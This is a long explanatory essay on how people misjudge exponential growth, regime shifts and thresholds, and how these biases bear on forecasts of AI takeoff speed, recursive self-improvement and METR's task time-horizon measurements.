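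Logarithmic axes also cause errors. In an experiment at Vilnius University, reported in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), 95 students read a graph of COVID-19 cases in three countries. One point was halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis, so its value was about 300. Only 42 percent of students gave that answer, and many said 500. With a linear axis, 86 percent were right. Students did better with the logarithmic axis when predicting which of two outbreaks a third country would follow, with 96 percent correct against 60 percent with the linear axis. Computer science students did no better than students of foreign languages. In earlier research that the paper cites, even professional ecologists read graphs more accurately with linear axes.

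### Knowing what to calculate

Cordes and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from arithmetic. Their participants were 76 German business students who had studied compound interest at length the year before. They answered 14 questions about investments and savings with only pen and paper, then answered the same questions with a pocket calculator. The share of answers within 10 percent of the correct value rose from 7.9 percent without the calculator to 74.5 percent with it.

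The remaining errors were conceptual, meaning that the student did not know what to calculate. About half came from two questions about savings plans with a deposit every year. Only 9.9 percent of answers to those were close, even with the calculator. These questions are difficult because each deposit grows for a different length of time. For example, $1,000 deposited at the start of every year for 20 years, at 5 percent interest, grows to about $34,700. Someone who applies the formula for a single deposit to the full $20,000 gets about $53,100. That answer is too high, so conceptual errors don't always lead to underestimates, as exponential growth bias does.

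Forecasting AI progress by extending a single trend with a fixed doubling time is as simple as the easiest of these questions. A forecast that combines spending, chips and better algorithms is about as hard as projecting a savings plan, or harder, because these factors grow at different rates and affect one another.

### Overconfidence

Overconfidence makes people less likely to check an estimate, though it doesn't lower the estimate by itself. In the Cordes experiment, students working without a calculator gave their answers a 37 percent chance of being within 10 percent of the truth, but only 7.9 percent were.

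Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, measured the same thing with money. They asked students at the Claremont Colleges 32 questions about growing assets and paid up to $25 for accuracy on one of them, chosen at random. Beforehand, students said what they would pay for the correct answer to each question, under rules that made an honest bid the best strategy. Students who received no help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth at least $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70. Of all the students, 86 percent overrated their own answers, and those with the strongest growth bias tended to overrate theirs the most.

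The students also bid for the use of a spreadsheet, offering about $4.50 on average. In nearly half of all cases, they valued it as highly as the correct answer. Yet the 36 students who received one earned only 14 cents more than those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they had paid what they offered, they would have ended up with less money than the students without one.

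The calculator was far more useful to the German students than the spreadsheet was to the Californians. This may be partly because Levy and Tasoff missed a modest benefit from the spreadsheet, since the spreadsheet group was small and had done slightly worse than the others in an unpaid first round. A better explanation is probably that the German students had learned the relevant formulas, and most could apply them to 12 of the 14 questions. Even they overrated the calculator on the savings-plan questions, offering €8.65 for a device that raised their earnings by €1.62.

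### An expert with a spreadsheet

A spreadsheet removes the arithmetic error, which was the largest source of wrong answers among the German students. Given a seven-month doubling time, it will show a thousandfold rise in six years, even if the forecaster finds that hard to believe. An expert can also fit a curve statistically instead of by eye, which avoids most of the errors caused by noise and badly chosen axes.

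Anchoring, damping and the preference for familiar shapes can affect an expert who uses forecasting software, because the expert still has to choose the type of curve and decide when growth will slow. Early data often fit several curves about equally well, which gives prior expectations more influence over these choices. A forecaster who expects trends to flatten can set a low ceiling in a logistic model and get a low forecast even if the calculation is correct.

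Forecasters can also adjust a statistical forecast by hand. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* describes this as standard practice among people who predict product sales, and it can introduce substantial bias. Someone who anchors on the present level of AI might cut a forecast of a thousandfold increase to tenfold because the larger number looks absurd. Professional incentives may not prevent this, since paying people for accuracy did not weaken the anchoring effect in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

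People can also remain overconfident when they use tools. On the savings-plan questions, students with a calculator thought they had a 59 percent chance of being close, about six times their actual success rate. An expert who has put the wrong model into a spreadsheet could also trust the result too much.

If doubling times are getting shorter, even an expert who expects exponential rather than linear growth may anchor on the latest one. In the earlier example of superexponential growth, the second doubling takes nine months. A forecaster who assumes that every later doubling will also take nine months predicts about 13 for year three, but the true value is 28. The forecast is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, where the actual growth curves upward.

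None of these experiments tested whether experts make that mistake, and none included a jump. In every forecasting task, the series kept following the same rule that had generated the numbers participants had already seen.

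## Sudden change, and steady change that looks sudden

In a regime shift, the process that generates the data changes, so past data no longer reflect the current process. AI progress could jump this way if researchers found a much better training method. Steady progress could also look like a jump, because people only notice it past a certain point. Psychologists have studied how people respond to regime shifts, but apparent jumps have more to do with arithmetic and measurement.

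### Detecting a change in the rule

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people notice that a rule has changed. A computer drew balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each of ten draws, it could switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. After each draw, 40 participants at the University of Chicago estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

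The screen always displayed q, the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2 to 20 percent, and how much the urns differed. We can express this difference as a ratio d, the share of red balls in the red urn divided by the share in the blue urn. It was 1.5 when the urns were 60 and 40 percent red, so that each ball gave little evidence about which urn it came from, and 9 when they were 90 and 10 percent red.

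Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. Let o be the current odds that the switch has happened, starting at zero. Before each draw, the chance q of a switch raises the odds to (o + q)/(1 − q). A blue ball then multiplies the odds by d, and a red ball divides them by d. With q at 2 percent and d at 1.5, a blue ball on the first draw raises the probability of a switch to 3 percent, and a second blue ball raises it to 7 percent. With q at 20 percent and d at 9, the same two balls raise it to 69 percent and then 96 percent.

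Massey and Wu predicted that people would respond mainly to the balls and too little to q and d, a tendency they called system neglect. If someone answered 30 percent after the first blue ball in both settings, that answer would be ten times the correct value in the stable, noisy setting and less than half the correct value in the unstable, clear one. So system neglect leads people to react too little in unstable settings with clear signals relative to stable settings with noisy ones, but it doesn't predict whether they react too little or too much overall.

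In this experiment, people on average underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations of q and d. In the most unstable and clear setting, a typical blue ball justified raising the estimate by 23 percentage points, and people raised it by 12. In the most stable and noisy setting, it justified a rise of 6 points, and people raised it by 2. The shortfall was larger in the unstable setting in percentage points but smaller as a share of the correct change, so this comparison alone is weak evidence for system neglect. The model Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers is stronger evidence, because it shows people giving q and d too much weight when they were low and too little when they were high.

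A second experiment removed the ambiguity by comparing cases with the same correct answer. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones imply a 41 percent chance of a switch if q is 5 percent and d is 1.5. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies the same chance if q is 15 percent and d is 4. People gave higher probabilities when the evidence for a change came from the order of the balls than when it came from the values of q and d.

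In a third experiment, 50 students earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the color of the next ball. This time they mostly overreacted, changing their predictions 42 percent more often than they would have by following Bayes' rule. They first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was on average 11 percent in the most stable and noisy setting, but waited until it was 90 percent in the most unstable and clear one. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give probabilities anchor on their previous estimate and adjust it too little, whereas people who choose between red and blue can't make small adjustments.

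*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern in 30 people during brain scans. The replication isn't fully independent, because George Wu worked on both papers.

Participants in these experiments had to notice a change that might already have happened, which is easier than foreseeing one. They also knew q and d, whereas an AI forecaster has to guess how often the field's rules change and how informative a surprising benchmark result is. Forecasters should worry about overreacting to a new result if they think AI progress is stable and benchmarks are noisy, and about underreacting if they think the field is unstable and the results are clear.

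### Why people update too little, or too much

Older research found that people change their minds too slowly. Ward Edwards reviewed it in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968) and estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. Suppose a bag is equally likely to contain 70 percent red balls or 30 percent, with the rest blue, and someone draws eight red balls and four blue. The four extra red balls make the mostly red bag 97 percent likely. A person who gives four observations the weight of one would say 70 percent. Edwards thought that people understood what each ball meant by itself and mainly had trouble combining the evidence.

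A person like this would accept a jump in AI capability later than the evidence justifies. But the bias depends on how informative the evidence is. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that it shrank when each observation carried less information. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) found that it can reverse, with people inferring too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. This pattern appeared in experiments, and in sports betting and financial markets, where people have money at stake.

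How people react to information also depends on the question they have to answer. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) gave people the same information for two tasks. They underreacted when they had to infer the current state, but overreacted when they had to forecast what would happen next. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that surveys of economic and financial forecasts also find mostly overreaction, especially at longer horizons. That finding is hard to reconcile with a general human tendency to expect too little change, although those forecasters were not extrapolating fast exponential growth.

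### Rare events

Jumps are usually rare, and how people treat a rare event depends on how they learned about it. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2. Most people who read a description of the options choose the certain loss, as if they overweighted the rare event, while most who learn about the options by trying them choose the gamble, as if they underweighted it.

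Limited experience explains much of this difference. Someone who tries the gamble ten times has a 35 percent chance of never seeing the loss. If the loss had a probability of 5 percent, that chance would be 60 percent. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) analyzed more than 70,000 choices and found that small samples were the largest cause. Some of the difference remained even when people's samples matched the true probabilities.

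No AI takeoff has happened, so people can only know about one from descriptions, which should lead them to give it too much weight. But they also have years of experience with AI that didn't take off, which should lead them to give it too little. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger. Experience can also make people either calmer about a danger or more alert to it. Hertwig and Wulff describe a hotel in Seoul where guests went on eating breakfast after news of a North Korean missile test, one of 147 between 1984 and March 2020. Yet South Korea responded quickly to COVID-19, probably because an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015 had gone badly.

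### Normalcy bias

"Normalcy bias" is a popular name for the tendency to disbelieve or play down warnings of disaster. There is good evidence that people seldom act on the first warning they hear. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviews this evidence for floods, earthquakes, nuclear accidents and other hazards. People call relatives, turn on the radio and ask what the neighbors are doing, and they may wait for a second, third or fourth official warning. Checking whether an alarm is real is sensible, though it can look like denial.

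In 2018, only 0.74 percent of people evacuated during heavy rain in Hiroshima Prefecture, where a landslide had killed 75 people four years earlier. According to *Can nudges save lives?*, the authorities had promoted disaster education in the years between, and the share of residents who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes had risen from 13 to 57 percent. The low evacuation rate doesn't show that people misjudged the danger, because a rain warning covers far more homes than a landslide will hit, and leaving home in a storm is also risky. To demonstrate a bias, researchers would have to compare residents' estimates of the risk with the actual risk.

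Aftershock warnings in California provide somewhat better evidence. Residents of Santa Cruz County, where an earthquake had done more damage, were more likely to take precautions than residents of San Francisco. *Communication about environmental health risks* suggests this was because people who hadn't been harmed by the main earthquake didn't expect to be harmed by the aftershocks either.

People also overreact to warnings. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, over ten times as many people evacuated as the authorities had advised to leave. According to Mileti and Peek, 83 percent of those who left cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

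Most of this research measures how people respond to warnings or to evidence of a change, and it finds both overreaction and underreaction. None of it shows that people always underpredict jumps. Someone who updates slowly will be late to accept that AI has jumped, but may still have given the jump a high enough probability beforehand.

### Thresholds

Smooth progress can look like a jump when a task succeeds only if every step succeeds. If an AI completes each step correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes all n steps with probability p^n. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 50-step task about 0.5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the task 61 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent per step, 95 percent of the time.

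The table below shows an AI that starts out getting one step in ten wrong and halves its error rate every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 59% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 77% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 88% | 28% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 98% | 86% | 21% |
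| 6 | 0.16% | 99% | 92% | 46% |

Someone who needs 500-step tasks done would see nothing useful for three years and then rapid improvement, while someone who follows the error rate would see it halve each year. The length of task that the AI completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it doubles every year, from about 7 steps to more than 400. METR's time horizon measures something similar for real tasks, using human working time instead of steps.

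The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but an AI may notice a mistake and fix it. If an AI with 90 percent reliability per step fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would do as well as one with 99 percent reliability, and its success rate on a 50-step task would rise from 0.5 percent to 61 percent. A new method for training AIs to check their work could cause that change all at once. So a sharp rise in success rates may come from steady progress or from a real jump in one component, and only data on the components can show which.

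### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, AI researchers argued about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more scored much higher. The paper argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

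Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often came from the scoring. The arithmetic test gave no credit unless every digit was right. A model with a 50 percent chance of getting each digit right will get a five-digit answer right only 3 percent of the time, while one with a 90 percent chance will do so 59 percent of the time. When the researchers counted how many changes an answer needed to become correct, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities they found in a large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made ordinary image-recognition models appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough scoring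 rule.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual improvement. Wei later defended such scoring, arguing that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for an answer that is nearly right. All-or-nothing scores do often show when a system becomes useful, but scores that give partial credit show the progress leading up to that point.

Later work found that scoring explains much of the apparent suddenness, but not all of it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, even with gradual scores, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, and then they began to improve. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice results are especially hard to predict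 because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer.

Some of these changes are still predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. From the results, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

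If researchers find the smooth measure only after an ability has appeared, they can show that progress was gradual, but the ability will still have surprised forecasters.

The choice of measure also affects how fast AI seems to be improving today. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon rises exponentially. Neither shows a jump, and the two trends are compatible if each additional point on the index multiplies the time horizon by the same factor.

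### The human yardstick

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, suggested another reason why steady progress could look sudden. People treat a "village idiot" and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, he argued, but on a scale that covers all possible minds, the two would be almost at the same point. Suppose that scale has 100 points, humans occupy two of them, and AI gains one point a year. AI could then spend decades below the least capable person and pass the most capable one two years after reaching human level.

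The argument depends on the human range being narrow compared with the speed of progress. Nobody has a unit of general intelligence to check this with, but chess has a rating system. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A program that starts 800 points behind a given player and gains 50 points a year will score 1 percent against them at first, 9 percent after eight years, 50 percent after 16 and 91 percent after 24. jzhao.xyz's *step changes from steady progress* makes the general point that results against a fixed opponent follow an S-curve, so years of improvement barely change the results until the two are close in strength.

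Chess also shows that the human range can be wide. A beginner and a world champion are roughly 2,000 points apart, which is 40 years of progress at 50 points a year. The program Mac Hack VI was playing amateurs in tournaments in 1967, 30 years before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Being overtaken could feel fairly sudden to each player, but computers took decades to overtake them all. Yudkowsky's point is therefore a good reason not to assume that AI will linger at human level, but we can't use it to predict how quickly AI will pass through that level.

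### When small changes count as a real one

People who watch a series closely still have to decide when its ups and downs amount to lasting change. *The Tipping Point of Perceived Change* (O'Brien and Klein, 2017) reports ten studies of this decision and concludes that people "demand less evidence to diagnose lasting decline than lasting improvement" (quoted in ArtsJournal). After a few poor grades, bad games or gained pounds, participants concluded that someone's intellect, athletic ability or health had really changed, but they dismissed the corresponding good signs as flukes. They also read more into the same graph of the economy or public health when it was presented as showing a decline.

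The same AI result can be an improvement to one person and a decline to another. A translator who expects to lose work might declare a turning point after two or three impressive systems, while someone who hopes for better translations might still attribute those systems' results to luck. O'Brien and Klein didn't test this case, but their results suggest that how soon people notice a change depends partly on whether they welcome it.

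People may also overweight changes that cross a line between categories. *Perceiving attitude change* found that a shift in someone's opinion from negative to positive looks larger than an equal shift that stays on one side. It ran six main experiments and several smaller ones, with 2,880 participants in total. If people judge abilities the same way, the step from "can't do it" to "can do it" will seem bigger than an equal improvement before or after.

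### Horses and engines

People debating AI often compare it to the replacement of horses by engines, which is hard to classify. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, writes that this comparison was one of the most common objections to his claim that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would not make human labor worthless.

The replacement of horses by engines looks at first like steady progress crossing a threshold. Steam engines turned less than 1 percent of their fuel's energy into work in the early eighteenth century, and well over 10 percent by 1900. For most of that time they barely reduced the demand for horses. Railways even increased it, because horses carried goods to and from the stations. American farms had about 8 million horses and mules in 1870 and more than 24 million in 1910. The number peaked at about 26 million a few years later,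 then fell to about 3 million by 1960. Anyone who extrapolated the number of horses in 1910, on any scale, would have predicted a rise instead of this fall.

The fall took more than 40 years, though, and averaged about 5 percent a year. It was slow because horses did many jobs, and engines became good enough for each at a different time, as with the tasks of different lengths in the table above. Within a single job, the change could be fast. Horses and mules still worked most of America's street railway track in 1890, but almost none of it by 1902. On farms, early tractors could plow but couldn't easily weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, so many farmers kept their horses until the 1920s, when manufacturers introduced tractors that could.

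Real breaks in technology also played a part. Electric motors replaced streetcar horses, and gasoline engines replaced most other horses. Both were new kinds of machine that did work a better steam engine could not have done. Whether they count as a jump depends on the measure. The power available from engines of all kinds grew fairly smoothly, while the power available from an engine light enough for a carriage rose abruptly from almost nothing.

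A forecaster in 1880 could have correctly extended the trend in steam engine efficiency and still not predicted that engines would replace horses. To predict that, they would also have needed to know how good an engine had to be for each job, and that inventors would soon produce a different kind of engine.

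## What a fast or discontinuous AI takeoff would be

Writers on AI takeoff often use "slow" and "fast" loosely, much as one could call the replacement of horses by engines either sudden or gradual. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researchers Paul Christiano and Tom Davidson each proposed a stricter definition, but the same events can count as fast under one definition and slow under another.

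### Measures of takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A takeoff, in his sense, begins when a machine reaches roughly human-level general intelligence and ends when it is superintelligent, meaning that it far exceeds people in virtually every field. It is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would give governments time to pass laws and found new institutions, but a fast one would be over before most people had heard of it.

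Christiano used economic growth instead. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires 19 percent a year. Even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen. He also pointed out that a slow takeoff means more change early on, because AI below human level would already be transforming the economy. If a slow and a fast takeoff end on the same date, AI is more capable in the slow one at every earlier point.

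*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff speed by the time between AI that could do 20 percent of human cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. "Could" means the AI is capable of the work, whether or not any company uses it. Davidson's central estimate was about three years, with far more capable AI within another year.

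Suppose AI can do 20 percent of this work at the start of year 1 and all of it at the end of year 3. It becomes superintelligent six months later, and world output doubles during year 5. If companies adopt AI as soon as it is good enough, output might grow by 10, 15, 25 and 30 percent in years 1 to 4. If regulation, old equipment and wary customers slow adoption, it might grow by only 3, 4, 5 and 8 percent.

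| | Quick adoption | Delayed adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | 6 months (moderate) | 6 months (moderate) |
| Davidson: 20 percent of work to all of it | 3 years | 3 years |
| Total growth of output in years 1 to 4 | 106 percent | 21 percent |
| Christiano: a four-year doubling first? | Yes (slow) | No (fast) |

The AI is the same in both columns, but delayed adoption makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's test because the economy barely changes until it changes all at once. Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" may therefore agree about AI and disagree only about how quickly companies will adopt it.

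Speed is also separate from continuity. The blogger Scott Alexander compares Davidson's forecast to Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down safely even though no point is much higher than its immediate neighbors. Davidson's curve has no jump, but AI still goes from doing a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in less time than many university degrees take. A takeoff could also be discontinuous but slow in Bostrom's sense, if a single invention delivered 20 years of progress overnight and AI then took decades to go from human level to superintelligence.

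### How AI research could feed on itself

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

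Good's argument shows that a feedback loop could exist, but not that it would speed up. Designing a better successor might be harder for each machine than it was for the one before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction in his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes. If the number had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what the equivalent number is for AI, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself.

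Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research nonprofit, have tried to estimate that number for AI software, using their version of the loop.

1. AI does research on AI software, for example on training methods.
2. Better software lets the same chips run more capable AI, or more copies of it.
3. This AI gets more research done each month.
4. The easiest improvements are now gone, so the next one takes more research than the last.

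The loop speeds up if AI's research output grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. To put this in a formula, let R be all the research done so far and A the capability of AI software, both starting at 1. Suppose that A doubles r times whenever R doubles, so that A = R^r. If AI does all the research, the pace of research is proportional to A:

dR/dt = cA = cR^r, where c is a constant.

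Growth speeds up if r is greater than 1, is exponential if r is 1, and slows down if r is less than 1. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last.

If r = 2, capability doubles each time total research grows by 41 percent, so each doubling needs 1.41 times as much new research as the last. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the first ten take about three years and four months in total.

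If r = 0.5, capability doubles only when total research quadruples, so each doubling needs four times as much new research as the last. AI that works twice as fast therefore takes twice as long to complete each doubling. The first four doublings take one, two, four and eight years, and the first ten take 1,023 years in total. AI is still improving itself in this case, but progress slows.

In the earlier example of superexponential growth, each doubling took three quarters as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), put r between 0.4 and 3.6 when the process begins, with a median of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling would take 89 percent as long as the previous one. Their range includes both fading growth and rapid acceleration, so the formula can't show which to expect until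 someone measures r much more precisely.

The formula also leaves out experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and faster thinking doesn't produce more chips. Suppose research depends equally on labor and computing power, so that doubling both doubles the pace, but doubling labor alone raises it by only 41 percent. With a fixed number of chips, growth then speeds up only if r is greater than 2. More generally, if labor has a weight of s between 0 and 1, r times s must exceed 1. The value of 1.2 for r implies acceleration if experiments are ignored, but it would imply fading growth if s were below 0.83.

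Davidson illustrates how fast AI software might improve if experiments were no obstacle. Suppose 20,000 researchers currently double its quality every two years, so that a doubling takes 40,000 years of work, and suppose a later doubling takes a hundred times as much, or 4 million years. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that had just trained an AI as good as a human researcher might be able to run 100 million copies with a tenth of the computing power it used for training. The copies would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson allows about a month. In practice, 100 million researchers would get in one another's way, and most would be waiting for chips.

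AI could also ease the shortage by designing better chips or helping to build more of them, but factories take years to build. Feedback could be quickest in software, because a developer can start using a better training method without building anything. Wherever the feedback comes from, acceleration ends once r falls too low, for instance because the software already makes nearly the best possible use of the chips.

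### What could cause a jump

Feedback makes a curve steeper but not discontinuous. A jump needs some other cause, and writers on takeoff have mainly proposed two.

One possible cause of a discontinuous takeoff is the discovery of a single idea that separates today's AI systems from far more general ones. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, support this possibility with a comparison to evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains are similar in many ways, and human brains are about three times as large, yet only humans have gone to the moon. On this view, a small change in design can bring many new abilities at once, and past AI trends would give little warning.

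The other is unused computing power, which researchers call a hardware overhang. If the world already has enough chips to run millions of capable AIs but nobody knows how to write the software, the first developer to work it out can start running them immediately. Davidson's 100 million copies would be a jump of this kind if the previous AI had been useless for research, but a much smaller step if that AI could already do nine tenths of the work.

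A pause in training could also create an overhang. Suppose the computing power used to train the largest AI doubles every year, but developers stop training for four years while chipmakers continue. If developers then use all the new chips at once, the computing power used for training would jump 16-fold. By AI Impacts' measure, that jump would be zero years ahead of the earlier trend, because it would only catch up to it. It would still surprise anyone who had come to think of the pause as normal.

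A jump can also lead to feedback. An insight that made AI good enough to do research could start the feedback loop, and growth after the jump would then be smooth but much steeper than before.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving. It is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI has a 50 percent chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. To measure task length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses experts' estimates instead. It then has an AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success at any task length, which falls as tasks get longer.

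The 50 percent success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, and AIs usually finish several times faster. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, though an experienced colleague might be faster. An AI with a two-hour time horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most office work depends on context and on other people.

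The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's data for 2019 to early 2025. An exponential fitted these data much better than a straight line or a superexponential hyperbola did. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used a larger set of tasks and compared different periods.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
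| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

These figures suggest that growth has sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already seen the same pattern in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, where he estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He saw no very large jumps.

The size of the speedup depends heavily on which tasks are used to measure it. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's older set of tasks and 89 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which makes the line between them steeper. Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier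 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may come from that easier range.

By May 2026, the tasks had become too easy for the best AIs, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

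The new figure is plausible given the earlier estimates. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times as long, or nearly three doublings, which would take about ten and a half months at the reported rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time is about 110 days, between the 131 days and the 89 days in the table. It is much shorter than the seven months METR first reported, but it doesn't show that growth sped up again during 2026.

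### Tasks that need judgment

Developers train AI on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that pass a computer's check. This is much harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. This matters for takeoff because AI can't do all the research in the feedback loop if it can't decide what is worth trying.

METR's November update included such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, AIs had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

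METR did, however, rate newer AIs such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for AIs a year earlier. A design above the bar would presumably be useful, so Newsroom America's account may be too harsh or METR's bar may be low. A few verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

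OpenAI reported a similar gap between the tasks in METR's original set and the work its employees give to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that the tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI are about 33 times shorter than benchmark scores suggest.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Better evidence on feedback would come from inside a company that builds AI. METR got some in 2026, when Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview about 15 employees between August 12 and October 29. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

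According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AIs on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

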